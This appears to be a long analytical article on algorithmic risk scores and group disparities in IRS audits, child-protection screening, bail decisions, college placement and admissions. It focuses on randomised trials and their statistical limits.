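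The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. One calculation counts a person with a 70 percent probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, which mixes the two groups and understates the gap in audit rates. Another calculation measures how steeply audit rates rise with the probability. It overstates the gap because the IRS audits people with typically Black names and neighbourhoods more often, whatever their race. The researchers confirmed the direction of both errors with North Carolina voter records, which list the race of about 2.5 million of the taxpayers, and concluded that the true gap lies between the two estimates.

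By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. About 70 percent of the gap comes from different audit rates among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Black claimants were about three to four times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Only about a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits its claimants heavily.

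To explain this, the researchers needed to know who had underreported their taxes, including people whom the IRS never chose to audit. Courts and child protection agencies have no comparable data, but the IRS audits a random sample of returns each year, almost line by line, to learn how much tax goes unpaid. Elzayn and colleagues pooled nearly 72,000 of these audits and treated them as representative of the country. They ranked the credit claimants by four rules, simulated auditing the top 1.45 percent under each, and estimated audit rates by race. Two of the rules assume perfect knowledge of what an audit would find, which no agency has. The other two use a tool trained on information available before an audit.

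| How the IRS picks returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Credits wrongly claimed, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Credits wrongly claimed, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| All underreported tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

A tool that predicts wrongly claimed credits produces audit rates very close to the actual ones. The IRS keeps its own method confidential, but government documents describe its main programme for these audits as having much the same aim. A tool that predicts all underreported tax, using largely the same information, reverses the gap in audit rates between groups.

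This is because the two aims lead to audits of different people. People usually claim too much credit by listing a child who does not qualify, for example because the child lived with them for half the year or less. Such errors appeared on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns, compared with 16 percent of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute to the difference, because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. These errors involve limited amounts, since the credit could not exceed $6,143 in 2014, but underreported business income has no such limit. Some self-employed people with good incomes hide so much of their income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit, and those with the largest amounts are disproportionately non-Black.

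Imperfect prediction also widens the gap in audit rates. The gap would be 1.1 percentage points if the IRS knew exactly who had claimed too much credit, but it is about 1.75 points when the IRS relies on a tool's predictions. The researchers suspect that the available information, such as custody records, predicts errors better for some groups than for others.

Switching the target would do little to reduce needless audits. About 89 percent of the returns picked by the credit tool contained some underreporting, compared with 90 percent for the tool that targeted all underreported tax. The switch would change who gets audited and raise the average amount found per audit from $5,952 to $10,164. Black claimants' audit rate would fall to about a quarter of everyone else's, so an equity auditor who wanted equal rates would object to this rule as well.

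Checking a return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, while checking other credit claims costs about $23. The new target would raise the proportion of these expensive audits from 3 to 93 percent, and the programme would cost nearly ten times as much. The extra money found per audit far exceeds the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of trained examiners would have to do many fewer audits.

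In 2023, after an early version of the study appeared, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel told the Senate that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that it audited Black taxpayers at higher rates. He later promised to substantially reduce mail audits of refundable credits. Elzayn and colleagues published their final version in 2025 with the same main estimate, which describes the system before any such change.

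More recent figures do not show whether the gap has narrowed. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still focus on the two ends of the income scale, but income is a poor guide to race, since the gap in 2014 was large even among people who claimed the same credit. The IRS also has a reason to keep looking for wrongly claimed credits. Improper payments rose from 21.9 percent of refundable credits in 2024 to 26.5 percent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025, according to *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026).

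### Why leaving race out was not enough

Neither the hospital tool nor the tax system used race, but both produced large racial gaps. Changing the predicted outcome nearly doubled the Black share of the hospital's top group and cut the simulated audit rate for Black claimants from 2.84 to 0.45 percent, still without using race. Neither study tested a tool that did use race, so their results can't be used to rank every possible remedy. But they show that an auditor who checks only the list of inputs will miss the most important design decision, which is the choice of outcome to predict.

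That decision is partly about policy, because data alone cannot settle whether the IRS should care more about a wrongly claimed child or an undeclared business. The hospital case is easier, because few people would defend giving less help to equally sick patients once they saw the figures. In child protection, the closest equivalent is the choice between predicting removal to foster care and predicting injury to the child. Injury is closer to the harm that matters, but it is rarer and records of it are incomplete.

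### What staff would do with the new tool

All these estimates assume that the tool alone makes the decision. This assumption fits much of tax enforcement. The programme that selected about three-quarters of the audited credit claims picks returns automatically, with no examiner reviewing the choice, so a new ranking would directly change who receives an audit letter. The assumption is much less realistic for bail and hospital care.

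The hospital data show how doctors responded to the old score. Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, and 19.2 percent of the patients who joined were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with the same scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score. Doctors knew their patients and could have corrected for what the tool missed, but they did so only slightly. They may have been weighing other things, such as who was willing to take part. It would be rash to assume that they would respond more to a better score than they did to the old score's errors.

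Judges have even more freedom to reject recommendations. The estimated 24.7 percent fall in missed court dates is based on the assumption that they would accept every one. If they accepted only some, the result would depend on which ones. This became a practical question when the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency funded work to build an algorithm for New York City, which Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) discuss.

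A recommendation can also change decisions for reasons unrelated to the quality of its prediction. Albright (2024) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 50 percent in borderline cases. She argues that it protected judges from blame if a person they released went on to commit a violent crime. Case files from before a tool existed do not show this effect, so re-running those decisions could not have predicted it.

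## A randomised trial in Colorado child protection

A randomised trial can measure how staff respond to a tool, which researchers have to assume when they re-run old decisions. Grimon and Mills ran a trial in a large Colorado county where hotline teams meet each weekday morning, and randomly selected which families' risk scores the teams could see. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and the analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The researchers used hospital records to see how the children fared, including those whose families no investigator had visited.

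### What the teams saw

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the county's tool, which scores children from 1 to 20 on their risk of removal to foster care. It uses a logistic regression, which weights and adds up several hundred pieces of information to produce a probability. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with the agency. It does not use race, ethnicity or disability. Given one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the tool ranks the removed child higher about 76 percent of the time.

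The current allegation is not an input either, so staff always had important information that the score left out. Before the trial, the agency trained them on cases where following the score would be a mistake. For example, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency. A child with a long history would probably get a high score, but staff should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

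After a team had heard the caller's account, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the scores. The screen showed a score for each child and displayed the highest in the household most prominently. The team then talked until it reached a unanimous decision. For families in the comparison group, the screen showed no score and the team discussed the case as usual.

Staff did not have to use the tool, and managers did not monitor whether they did. The teams' notes still record a score in 73 percent of the cases where one was available. Actual use was probably higher, since a team could look at a score without writing it down. The trial measures the average effect of giving staff access to the tool, including cases where they ignored it. An agency needs to know this effect when deciding whether to introduce a voluntary tool.

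### How chance assigned the families

The trial assigned whole households, because a team makes one decision for all the children in a home. Children took their mother's assignment and kept it if someone reported the family again. The average child appeared in about two reports, so this allowed the researchers to compare having the tool throughout with never having it. (Another Colorado trial assigned teams by the day, so a family could have a score at one meeting and none at the next.)

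The same staff handled both groups. If using the tool had taught them to make better decisions in general, the comparison families would have benefited too, and the trial would have understated the tool's effect. If the tool had drawn time and investigators away from the comparison families, the trial would have overstated its effect. Grimon and Mills checked for the second problem by comparing days when many families had scores with days when few did, and found no sign of it.

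The assignment went wrong in two ways. In the first months, the centre's software overwrote the assignments of some children, and the researchers dropped 238 of them from the analysis. A correction in March 2021 then introduced a new error. Where the records listed no mother, the software assigned each sibling separately, then put the whole family in the tool group if any sibling had been assigned to it. Three siblings therefore had a one in eight chance of joining the comparison group instead of one in two.

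About four-fifths of reports listed a mother and were not affected by the second error. For the other families, assignment was still random among those with the same number of children, so the researchers adjusted for that number. The two groups were similar overall, but children with an earlier hospital visit were slightly less likely to be in the tool group. This could exaggerate the tool's benefit, which was measured by hospital visits. In the 2025 version of the paper, adjusting for this and other characteristics reduced the estimated benefit only from 0.061 to 0.056 standard deviations.

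Vaithianathan's centre, which carried out the randomisation, had a stake in the result because it had developed the tool. The trial is also part of a wider research programme on risk models in human services that she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers. They registered the trial in advance and list their departures from the plan. Most importantly, the data for their main outcomes come from the state's hospital association, which had no part in building the tool.

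### Harm in hospital records

The agency decides whether to investigate a family or remove a child, but it has little control over hospital visits. Hospital records also cover children whose families the agency never investigated, which avoids much of the selective labels problem.

Grimon and Mills matched the children to statewide hospital records by name, birth date and sex. They left out visits in the first 30 days after each report, because an investigation can itself lead to a medical check. They then combined the following into a harm index: urgent visits, injuries, emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented (such as some asthma attacks), intentional injuries and diagnosed maltreatment. The 2026 version also includes exposure to drugs or other substances. The index puts each component on a common scale and gives each equal weight. A diagnosis of maltreatment, which is very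 rare, therefore raises a child's score much more than one urgent visit.

Access to the tool lowered the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, was 0.046. For comparison, children the agency removed during the trial scored about 0.34 standard deviations worse on the index than other children. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 percent (p = 0.068). The number of investigations did not change.

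These p-values imply wide 95 percent confidence intervals. The interval for the harm index runs from almost no benefit to about twice the estimate, and the interval for injuries runs from a fall of roughly 44 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The trial gives fairly good evidence that the tool did not make children less safe on average, but weaker evidence about how much it helped.

Grimon and Mills reported a stronger effect on injuries in 2025, a 29 percent fall in both the February and August versions of the paper. The main health results in those versions covered only the 3,431 children reported in the first year, so that each child had at least eight months of hospital records. This restriction was reasonable because the county gave staff scores for everyone once the trial ended, but the researchers had not planned it in advance. When they included all the children in 2025, the estimated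 effect on the harm index shrank from 0.061 to 0.049, close to the 2026 figure. The choice of sample therefore probably explains much of the 2026 revision.

The researchers had also registered the types of hospital visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. Most other ways of combining them that they tried in 2025 gave similar results. An index that recorded only whether a child had each type of visit, not how many, gave a similar estimate, but it was not statistically significant.

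Much of the benefit came from a few children with very many visits. In the 2025 analysis, 1.6 percent of comparison children were in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample on the harm index. At that rate, about 30 children in the tool group would have been in that worst 1 percent, but only around ten were. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p < 0.01), and these are the children an agency would most want to help. But the case for the tool depends heavily on this difference of about 20 children.

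The paper's estimate of financial benefits depends on the same children. It assumes that the tool spared each of them maltreatment with a lifetime cost of $250,000, which gives a total of $5 million. Building the tool cost $250,000, and maintaining it costs $15,000 a year. Even if the tool had prevented only two cases, the benefits would have been $500,000, more than the cost of building it and maintaining it for two years.

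The drop in hospital visits counted by the index seems unlikely to be due to frightened parents avoiding doctors. Visits for COVID-19 did not fall, and children in both groups went to hospital about 1.9 times on average. Cancer visits did not change either, but they were too rare to be strong evidence. The index still misses any abuse or neglect that never brings a child to a hospital.

### Better choices without following the score

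Colorado staff did not investigate more of the high-scoring families when they had the tool, which is the most obvious way a risk score could help. They investigated about the same share of reports with or without it, and the relationship between a family's score and its chance of investigation hardly changed. Supervisors responded differently in the Northampton County trial by Baron and colleagues, where foster placements and services rose for the children with the highest scores.

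Grimon and Mills argue that staff chose better among families with similar scores. Their main evidence is the later health of the children whom staff screened out. Suppose staff investigate 30 children in each of two groups of 100, and ten children in each group will come to harm if nobody steps in. Staff without the tool pick four of those ten, leaving six among the 70 they screen out. Staff with the tool pick six, leaving four. The screened-out children in the second group will then have fewer hospital visits, even though the agency did nothing for the screened-out children in either group.

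In the 2025 version, children whom staff screened out with the tool later scored 0.074 standard deviations lower on the harm index than those screened out without it. The standard error was 0.039, so the result falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level. The comparison is imperfect because some screened-out families received voluntary services and some were investigated after a later report. The estimate was similar but less precise among children whom the agency never investigated during the trial.

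Investigators found an injury on about 6 percent of the children they visited in the comparison group and about 11 percent in the tool group. The investigators could not see the scores, so the tool is unlikely to have made them look harder for injuries. The researchers also predicted how much harm each child would suffer, using information from before each report. Staff with the tool shifted investigations towards children with higher predicted harm.

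The tool gave staff almost no new facts, since they could already look up nearly everything that went into the score. The researchers suggest that the score saved staff the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think harder about what the new allegation meant given that history. In the 2025 analysis, notes from meetings with the tool were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039), and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059).

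These results are suggestive at best. The researchers planned the trial without knowing they would get the notes, and they chose the word lists after simpler searches for patterns had failed. A small increase in mentions of siblings is also weak evidence that fewer children were injured.

Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from the cases, about half of the total, in which the notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark. The tool also appeared to help more when discussions were long and when children had recently been in hospital. The score may have freed up attention for difficult cases, but there was also more harm to prevent in those cases.

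Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that the tool worked mainly as a reminder to consider family history, regardless of the score it displayed. If so, a less accurate score might have worked nearly as well. In that case, an auditor who examined only the score's accuracy and calibration would learn little about whether access to the tool helps children.

The account of how staff used the score has changed. Halfway through the trial, Grimon and Mills reported in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* that staff already paid attention to the kind of risk the tool measures, and that showing them the score seemed to improve their targeting further. A later draft found that staff with the tool relied slightly less on that risk than staff without it (p = 0.098). Grimon and Mills traced this result to 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where staff did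 not use the tool. When they removed these children from the sample, the pattern disappeared.

Removing them makes sense, because a tool that nobody opened could not have affected the decision. The exclusion causes no bias as long as a family's assignment did not influence which meeting heard its case. But the researchers chose to do this after seeing the results, and it changed their conclusion about staff behaviour. The finding that staff did not follow the score is plausible, but a second trial should check it.

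### Gaps in harm between groups

Without the tool, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in low-income families all had worse scores on the harm index than other children. The tool appears to have narrowed each of these gaps by roughly 50 to 80 percent. The table gives the estimates from the 2025 version in standard deviations of the harm index, with food stamps as the marker of low income. The last column is a rough calculation from the published estimates.

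| Group | Children | Gap without the tool | Change in the group's harm with the tool | Fall in the gap | Probability that the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 142 | 0.37 | −0.28 | 61% | 70% |
| Hispanic children | 630 | 0.22 | −0.21 | 84% | 93% |
| Girls | 1,765 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 61% | 87% |
| Children in families on food stamps | 2,207 | 0.14 | −0.09 | 53% | 92% |

None of the four reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for Black children is particularly uncertain. Their gap narrowed by 0.23 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.38, so this result could easily have arisen even if the tool had no effect on the gap or widened it. For Hispanic children, the gap narrowed by 0.18 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12.

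The change within each group matters more than the change in the gap between groups, and the evidence for it is stronger, at least for the larger groups. Children on food stamps made up nearly two-thirds of the sample, and their harm index fell by about 0.09 standard deviations, roughly twice the standard error of the estimate. The figure for girls is similar. Other children also seem to have benefited slightly, so there is no sign that the gaps narrowed because any group became worse off.

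Grimon and Mills also analyse the gaps using Bayesian methods. A conventional test measures how surprising the data would be if the tool had no effect. A Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to a range of possible effects, then updates them using the data. The researchers began by treating every change in a gap from a 200 percent fall to a 200 percent rise as equally likely. A fall of more than 100 percent would mean that the gap reversed. In this analysis, the results are informative about ethnicity, sex and income, but much less so about race.

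The last column of the table applies the same approach to the 2025 estimates. A 93 percent chance that the tool narrowed the Hispanic gap is a reasonable argument for trying it, and missing a threshold does not make that result evidence of no effect. But the starting assumption is generous, because it treats a complete reversal of a gap as no less likely than a change of a few percent, and most interventions in social policy have small effects. Someone who began by expecting a small effect in either direction would end up less confident that the gaps had narrowed, and would expect a much smaller change.

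The researchers made a stronger claim in the 2025 version. They tested the four gaps together and rejected, with a p-value below 0.001, the hypothesis that none of them had changed. This was hard to reconcile with the p-values for the separate gaps, which were 0.55, 0.15, 0.26 and 0.16. Four independent results with those p-values would combine to a p-value of about 0.2. These results are not independent, because a Hispanic girl whose family receives food stamps counts towards three of them. The researchers withdrew the combined test in the 2026 version because of a software error.

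### Investigations of Black children

In the comparison group, Black children were nearly twice as likely to be investigated as other children, even after adjusting for the tool's score. There were no detectable differences by sex, ethnicity or income.

The racial gap in investigation rates was largest among children with below-median scores. Grimon and Mills report that, without the tool, staff investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children. With the tool, the two rates were similar. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by 13 percentage points. If these figures are right, the tool roughly halved the overall racial gap.

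But the trial included only about 170 Black children, in a county that is 92 percent white. To see how little such a sample can reveal, suppose it had 85 Black children with the tool and 85 without, and that staff investigated about half of them. The standard error of the difference between the two investigation rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5/85 + 0.5 × 0.5/85) = 0.077

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level. This requires an effect of about 2.8 times the standard error, or 21 percentage points in this trial, so the trial could not reliably detect a smaller effect.

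Siblings make changes even harder to detect, because a team makes one decision for the whole household. The full sample has about 1.7 children per family. If the same ratio holds for the 170 Black children, they come from only about 100 families, and the smallest reliably detectable change rises to about 28 points. To detect a change of 13 points, a trial would need around 460 Black families, which would take more than six years to enrol at this trial's rate.

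The published estimate of the overall change is a fall of 13 points with a standard error of 10.9, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 8. The 2026 abstract's unqualified claim that the tool reduced surveillance of Black children is too strong for this estimate.

The larger effect among low-scoring children is easier to detect, but it rests on even fewer people, with as few as 23 children in some subgroups. In a subgroup of 23, the decision about one family with four children can change the investigation rate by 17 points. The size of the original gap is also unclear, because the paper's regression estimate is 43 points, not 60. Since staff investigated about 27 percent of the other children, a 60-point gap would mean that they investigated nearly nine out of ten low-scoring Black children.

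The agency had no record of race for 29 percent of children, so the researchers repeated the analysis with those children left out, with them counted as Black, and with information on race added from hospital records. The gap among low-scoring children shrank each time, by varying amounts. However, the researchers had not planned to divide children at the median score. Their registered plan used the full 1 to 20 scale, and that analysis gave an estimate only slightly larger than its standard error.

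Even a real reduction in this gap would not prove that unwarranted disparity had fallen by the same amount. The comparison is between children with the same score, but the score leaves out the current allegation and predicts removal, which the agency itself decides. Two children with a score of 5 can therefore be in very different danger. The harm index for low-scoring Black children was about the same with and without the tool, which is mildly reassuring, but there were too few of these children to exclude the possibility that screening out more of their families led to more harm.

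After the trial, Grimon and Mills spoke to social workers and arrived at a plausible explanation for the result. A low score may have given staff the confidence to close a report that they would otherwise have investigated because of beliefs about Black families in general. In the model by Gillis and colleagues, a race-blind score leaves the racial gap unchanged if staff read it as an average for similar families. If the effect in Colorado is real, it suggests that staff instead read the score as information about the particular family.

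### Whether the tool would have done better alone

Perhaps staff should have followed the score more often than they did. The trial had no tool-only group, so Grimon and Mills used the comparison group to estimate what would have happened if the tool had made every decision. They supposed that the agency investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, which keeps the number of investigations the same. Each child then falls into one of four categories.

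| | The ranking would investigate | The ranking would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Outcome known | Assume the child would have done no worse without a visit |
| Staff did not investigate | Try a range of benefits from a visit | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the tool, because it means that the ranking adds no harm when it passes over a child whom staff visited. In the bottom left cell, nobody knows how much a visit would have helped, so the researchers tried reductions in harm from zero to four standard deviations. They assumed that each visit has the same effect, except that no child's harm can fall below the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

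For example, suppose the ranking picks ten children whom staff had passed over, and seven of them never go to hospital for anything in the index. Then investigations, however effective, can improve the measured outcome only for the other three.

Even with these favourable assumptions, the tool alone did not reduce harm more than staff using the tool did, as long as a visit reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. The researchers consider larger effects unrealistic, because children in foster care differ from other children by less than half a standard deviation. Estimated harm was lower when staff used the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the exercise does not establish that automation would have been worse.

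It also tests only this tool and a simple rule for using it. Ranking children by predicted hospital harm instead of predicted removal was also unlikely to beat staff with the tool, perhaps because the predictions were poor. A hypothetical perfect ranking, based on what later happened to each child, did better than staff with the tool, provided that a visit reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation. Staff might therefore add less to a much better algorithm.

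Grimon and Mills found that the automatic ranking would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than staff with the tool did. This is probably because the score depends so heavily on past contact with the agency. The result is more secure than the estimates of harm because it requires only a count of who is in the top 30 percent, with no assumption about how much a visit helps. However, the agency did not know the ethnicity of about a third of the children.

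Black children were also nearly twice as likely as others to have an above-median score, so decisions based automatically on the score would have been unlikely to equalise investigation rates by race. This tool may have helped staff treat low-scoring Black families more like other low-scoring families, but a tool that does so can still produce large racial differences if an agency follows its ranking automatically.

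An agency could instead leave most decisions to staff but require an investigation at the top of the scale, as Allegheny County has done. Such a rule might have helped in the Colorado comparison group, where children with a score of 20 whom staff did not investigate went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When staff had access to the tool, the harm index for such children was 0.44 standard deviations lower (p = 0.071), even though staff screened out the same share of children with a score of 20. Letting staff see the score had therefore already brought most of the benefit of a mandatory rule. Requiring an investigation for every child with a score of 20 would have raised the total number of investigations by about a fifth.

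## Other randomised trials in child protection, courts and colleges

Another Colorado county, Douglas, tested a similar child protection score before the larger trial began. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, the county introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, which Maria Fitzpatrick and her co-authors evaluated. Grimon and Mills report that teams with the score spent slightly less time discussing cases and that investigation rates changed somewhat. The trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to the children, which Grimon and Mills attribute to disruption from COVID-19 and to the way the trial assigned the score.

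Douglas County assigned the score by day and team rather than permanently to each family. Suppose that having the score at a meeting reduces a child's later harm by one unit, and that callers report every family twice. If researchers randomise each family only once, families with the tool end up two units better off than families without it. If they randomise again at each meeting, half of the families in each original group have the score the second time, so the two groups differ by only one unit. Halving an effect quadruples the number of families a trial needs to detect it. Researchers could instead count how often each family had the score, but whether anyone reports a family again may depend on what staff decided the first time. A trial that cannot detect effects on children overall is also very unlikely to show whether Black and white children fared differently.

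The Northampton County trial by Baron and colleagues was more informative. It covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months and found that access to the score reduced later maltreatment referrals. Referrals are easier to misread than hospital visits, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom callers would report. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the extra foster placements rather than less maltreatment.

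### A risk score for one judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person can leave on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must deposit cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a score called the Public Safety Assessment changes that decision. The assessment rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violent crime. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or sex. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

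A court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received the score if the number was even. The trial enrolled people from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results cover 1,891 people from the first 12 months, about 40 percent of all enrolled cases. Grimon and Mills note that the trial included only one judge.

The score hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail. The rates below are calculated from the counts that Imai and colleagues published.

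| Group | People | Cash bail, judge alone | Cash bail, judge with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 888 | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| White | 1,003 | 23.4% | 25.0% |
| Women | 400 | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 1,491 | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| Everyone | 1,891 | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The racial gap narrowed from 3.9 to 1.3 percentage points, but the change has a standard error of about 4 points and could easily be noise. Imai and colleagues conclude that the score had little effect on racial differences. They also found suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men. In the raw counts, the gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 12 points, with a standard error of 4.5.

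The score influenced the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases without seeing it and 75.5 percent after seeing it, a difference well beyond what chance would explain. As in the larger Colorado trial, the tool changed who was selected more than how many were selected. These agreement rates don't show whether the new choices were better.

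### How to compare errors that nobody observes

The judge can make two kinds of error. In a miss, the judge gives a signature bond to someone whom the police then arrest for a new crime. In needless bail, the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, the records show misses but not needless bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by using the random assignment. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond must be about the same with and without the score. Each of these people gets either needless bail or a correct signature bond, so if one share rises, the other must fall by the same amount:

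needless bail with score − needless bail without = correct bonds without score − correct bonds with score

In the counts from Imai and colleagues, 494 of the 943 people in the group without the score (52.4 percent) got a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1 percent) in the group with the score. So needless bail fell by about 0.7 points, though its level in either group is unknown. Misses fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent, which brings the total fall in errors to about 1.7 points, with a standard error of 3.7. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined estimator, and also found no significant change in errors, overall or within any racial or sex group.

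The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, but the score's recommendation is available for every case. The next table compares these recommendations with the decisions the judge made without seeing them.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | People | What the records reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Same decision, so no difference in errors |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Same decision, so no difference in errors |
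| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | How the person behaved on a signature bond |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | Nothing about how the person would have behaved |

Only the last row is uncertain, and the method considers every possibility for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the police arrested 78 of the 195 people in the third row again and did not arrest the other 117. Following the recommendation would have avoided 78 misses but created 117 cases of needless bail. If all 89 people in the last row would have stayed out of trouble, the recommendation would have spared them needless bail, leaving a net increase of 28 cases. If none would have, the increase would be 117. Following the score alone would therefore lead to more needless bail than the judge's decisions in either case. The effect on the total number of errors is much less certain, ranging from 50 fewer to 128 more.

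The actual method also uses the people whose judge saw the score. They are a similar mix, but the judge released a somewhat different set, which narrows the range.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would lead to more needless bail than the judge's decisions, both overall and among non-white arrestees. For non-white arrestees, it would also lead to more errors in total. Automating the recommendation would therefore have placed an extra burden on them. The results for white arrestees were ambiguous, but this does not establish that the score affects the two groups differently, since one result can be significant and the other not when the underlying effects are similar.

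Whether the judge or the score is better also depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes, the data clearly favour the judge if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive. The data did not favour the score alone at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

The same data can test a tool that did not exist when the trial began, as long as the tool can make recommendations from the old files. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and bail. Llama 3 would also have set more needless bail than the judge in every group. They tested only one older model with one prompt, but an auditor could use the same approach to test each new version of a model without running another trial.

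The bounds measure needless bail, which is not the same as needless detention. Some people pay cash bail and go home, while others given a signature bond stay in jail because another authority wants them held. The method also counts bail as correct for anyone who would reoffend on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the crime. Finally, a judge who often sees the score may learn to guess it in cases where it is not shown, which would hide some of its effect.

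### Replacing a placement test in seven colleges

A tool had much larger effects in colleges, where it replaced a simple rule. Many US colleges use a test to decide whether new students can start college-level maths and English or must first take remedial courses, which cost tuition but earn no credit towards a degree. In *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) randomly assigned 12,526 students at community colleges in New York State to be placed by the usual test cut-off or by an algorithm. The algorithm used school grades, other records and usually the test scores to predict whether each student would pass the college-level course.

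The algorithm changed 55 percent of English placements, moving 49 percent of all students to a higher level and 6 percent to a lower one. It changed 23 percent of maths placements, moving 15 percent of students up and 8 percent down. First-term enrolment in college-level courses rose by 13.6 percentage points in English and 2.6 points in maths, and pass rates did not fall. On average, students attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits and earned 0.56 more college credits, a small gain since a typical course is worth three.

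Placement in college-level courses rose for every group that Bergman and colleagues examined. Some gaps narrowed and one widened:

- Black students gained more than white students in English.
- Hispanic students gained in maths, but less than white students did.
- Female students gained more than male students in maths.

Pass rates within each group stayed very close to those under the test. Students across groups also earned more credits, so the additional Black, Hispanic and female students were not being placed in college-level courses they were likely to fail.

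The trial also provides unusually good evidence about unwarranted disparity. Because the two systems placed students differently, the researchers could see how nearly every type of student performed in a college-level course, including many whom the old rule would have kept out. Among students who would do equally well, the test discriminated against several under-represented groups far more than the algorithm did. The effect of the selective labels problem can be unpredictable. In the same data, it nearly doubled the algorithm's prediction error in English but made almost no difference in maths.

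Part of the benefit came from letting more students into college-level courses, which a college could also do by lowering the test cut-off. Bergman and colleagues estimate that only about 10 percent of students benefit from remedial maths and 6 percent from remedial English, so a lower cut-off could have helped many students, but the trial did not include that option. The algorithm was also better at identifying students who would pass. In maths, students whom only the algorithm would place in the college-level course passed at a rate 10 percentage points higher than students whom only the test would place there. In English, the difference was 12 points.

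### Two scores for the same applicant

A selective university ran a randomised trial in its 2021–22 admissions cycle to test whether a higher algorithmic score makes admissions officers more likely to admit the same person (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). Showing officers deliberately lowered scores would have been unethical, so the researchers trained two similarly accurate models, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. For each of 19,545 applications, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random.

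The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, by two points on average. Showing officers the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Lee and colleagues see little evidence here that the score influences officers, and note that the data rule out effects much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an effect of one percentage point would raise their chance by a quarter. The trial therefore does not rule out an effect that applicants would care about.

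The results by group are even less certain. Among 1,740 applicants from under-represented minorities for whom the models disagreed, the higher score raised admission by an estimated 1.6 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The estimate was 0.5 points for first-generation students and almost zero for women. None of the three estimates was statistically significant.

The model trained on two years of data gave minority and first-generation applicants scores about half a point higher on average than the other model did. If the university had used a score as a cut-off, the choice of training data could have changed who got in. Officers also had essays, recommendation letters and the university's priorities to consider, and used the score mainly to decide which applications to look at first. The trial cannot show whether they gave the score little weight or just disregarded small differences.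 It also cannot show how decisions would have changed without a score, because every application had one.

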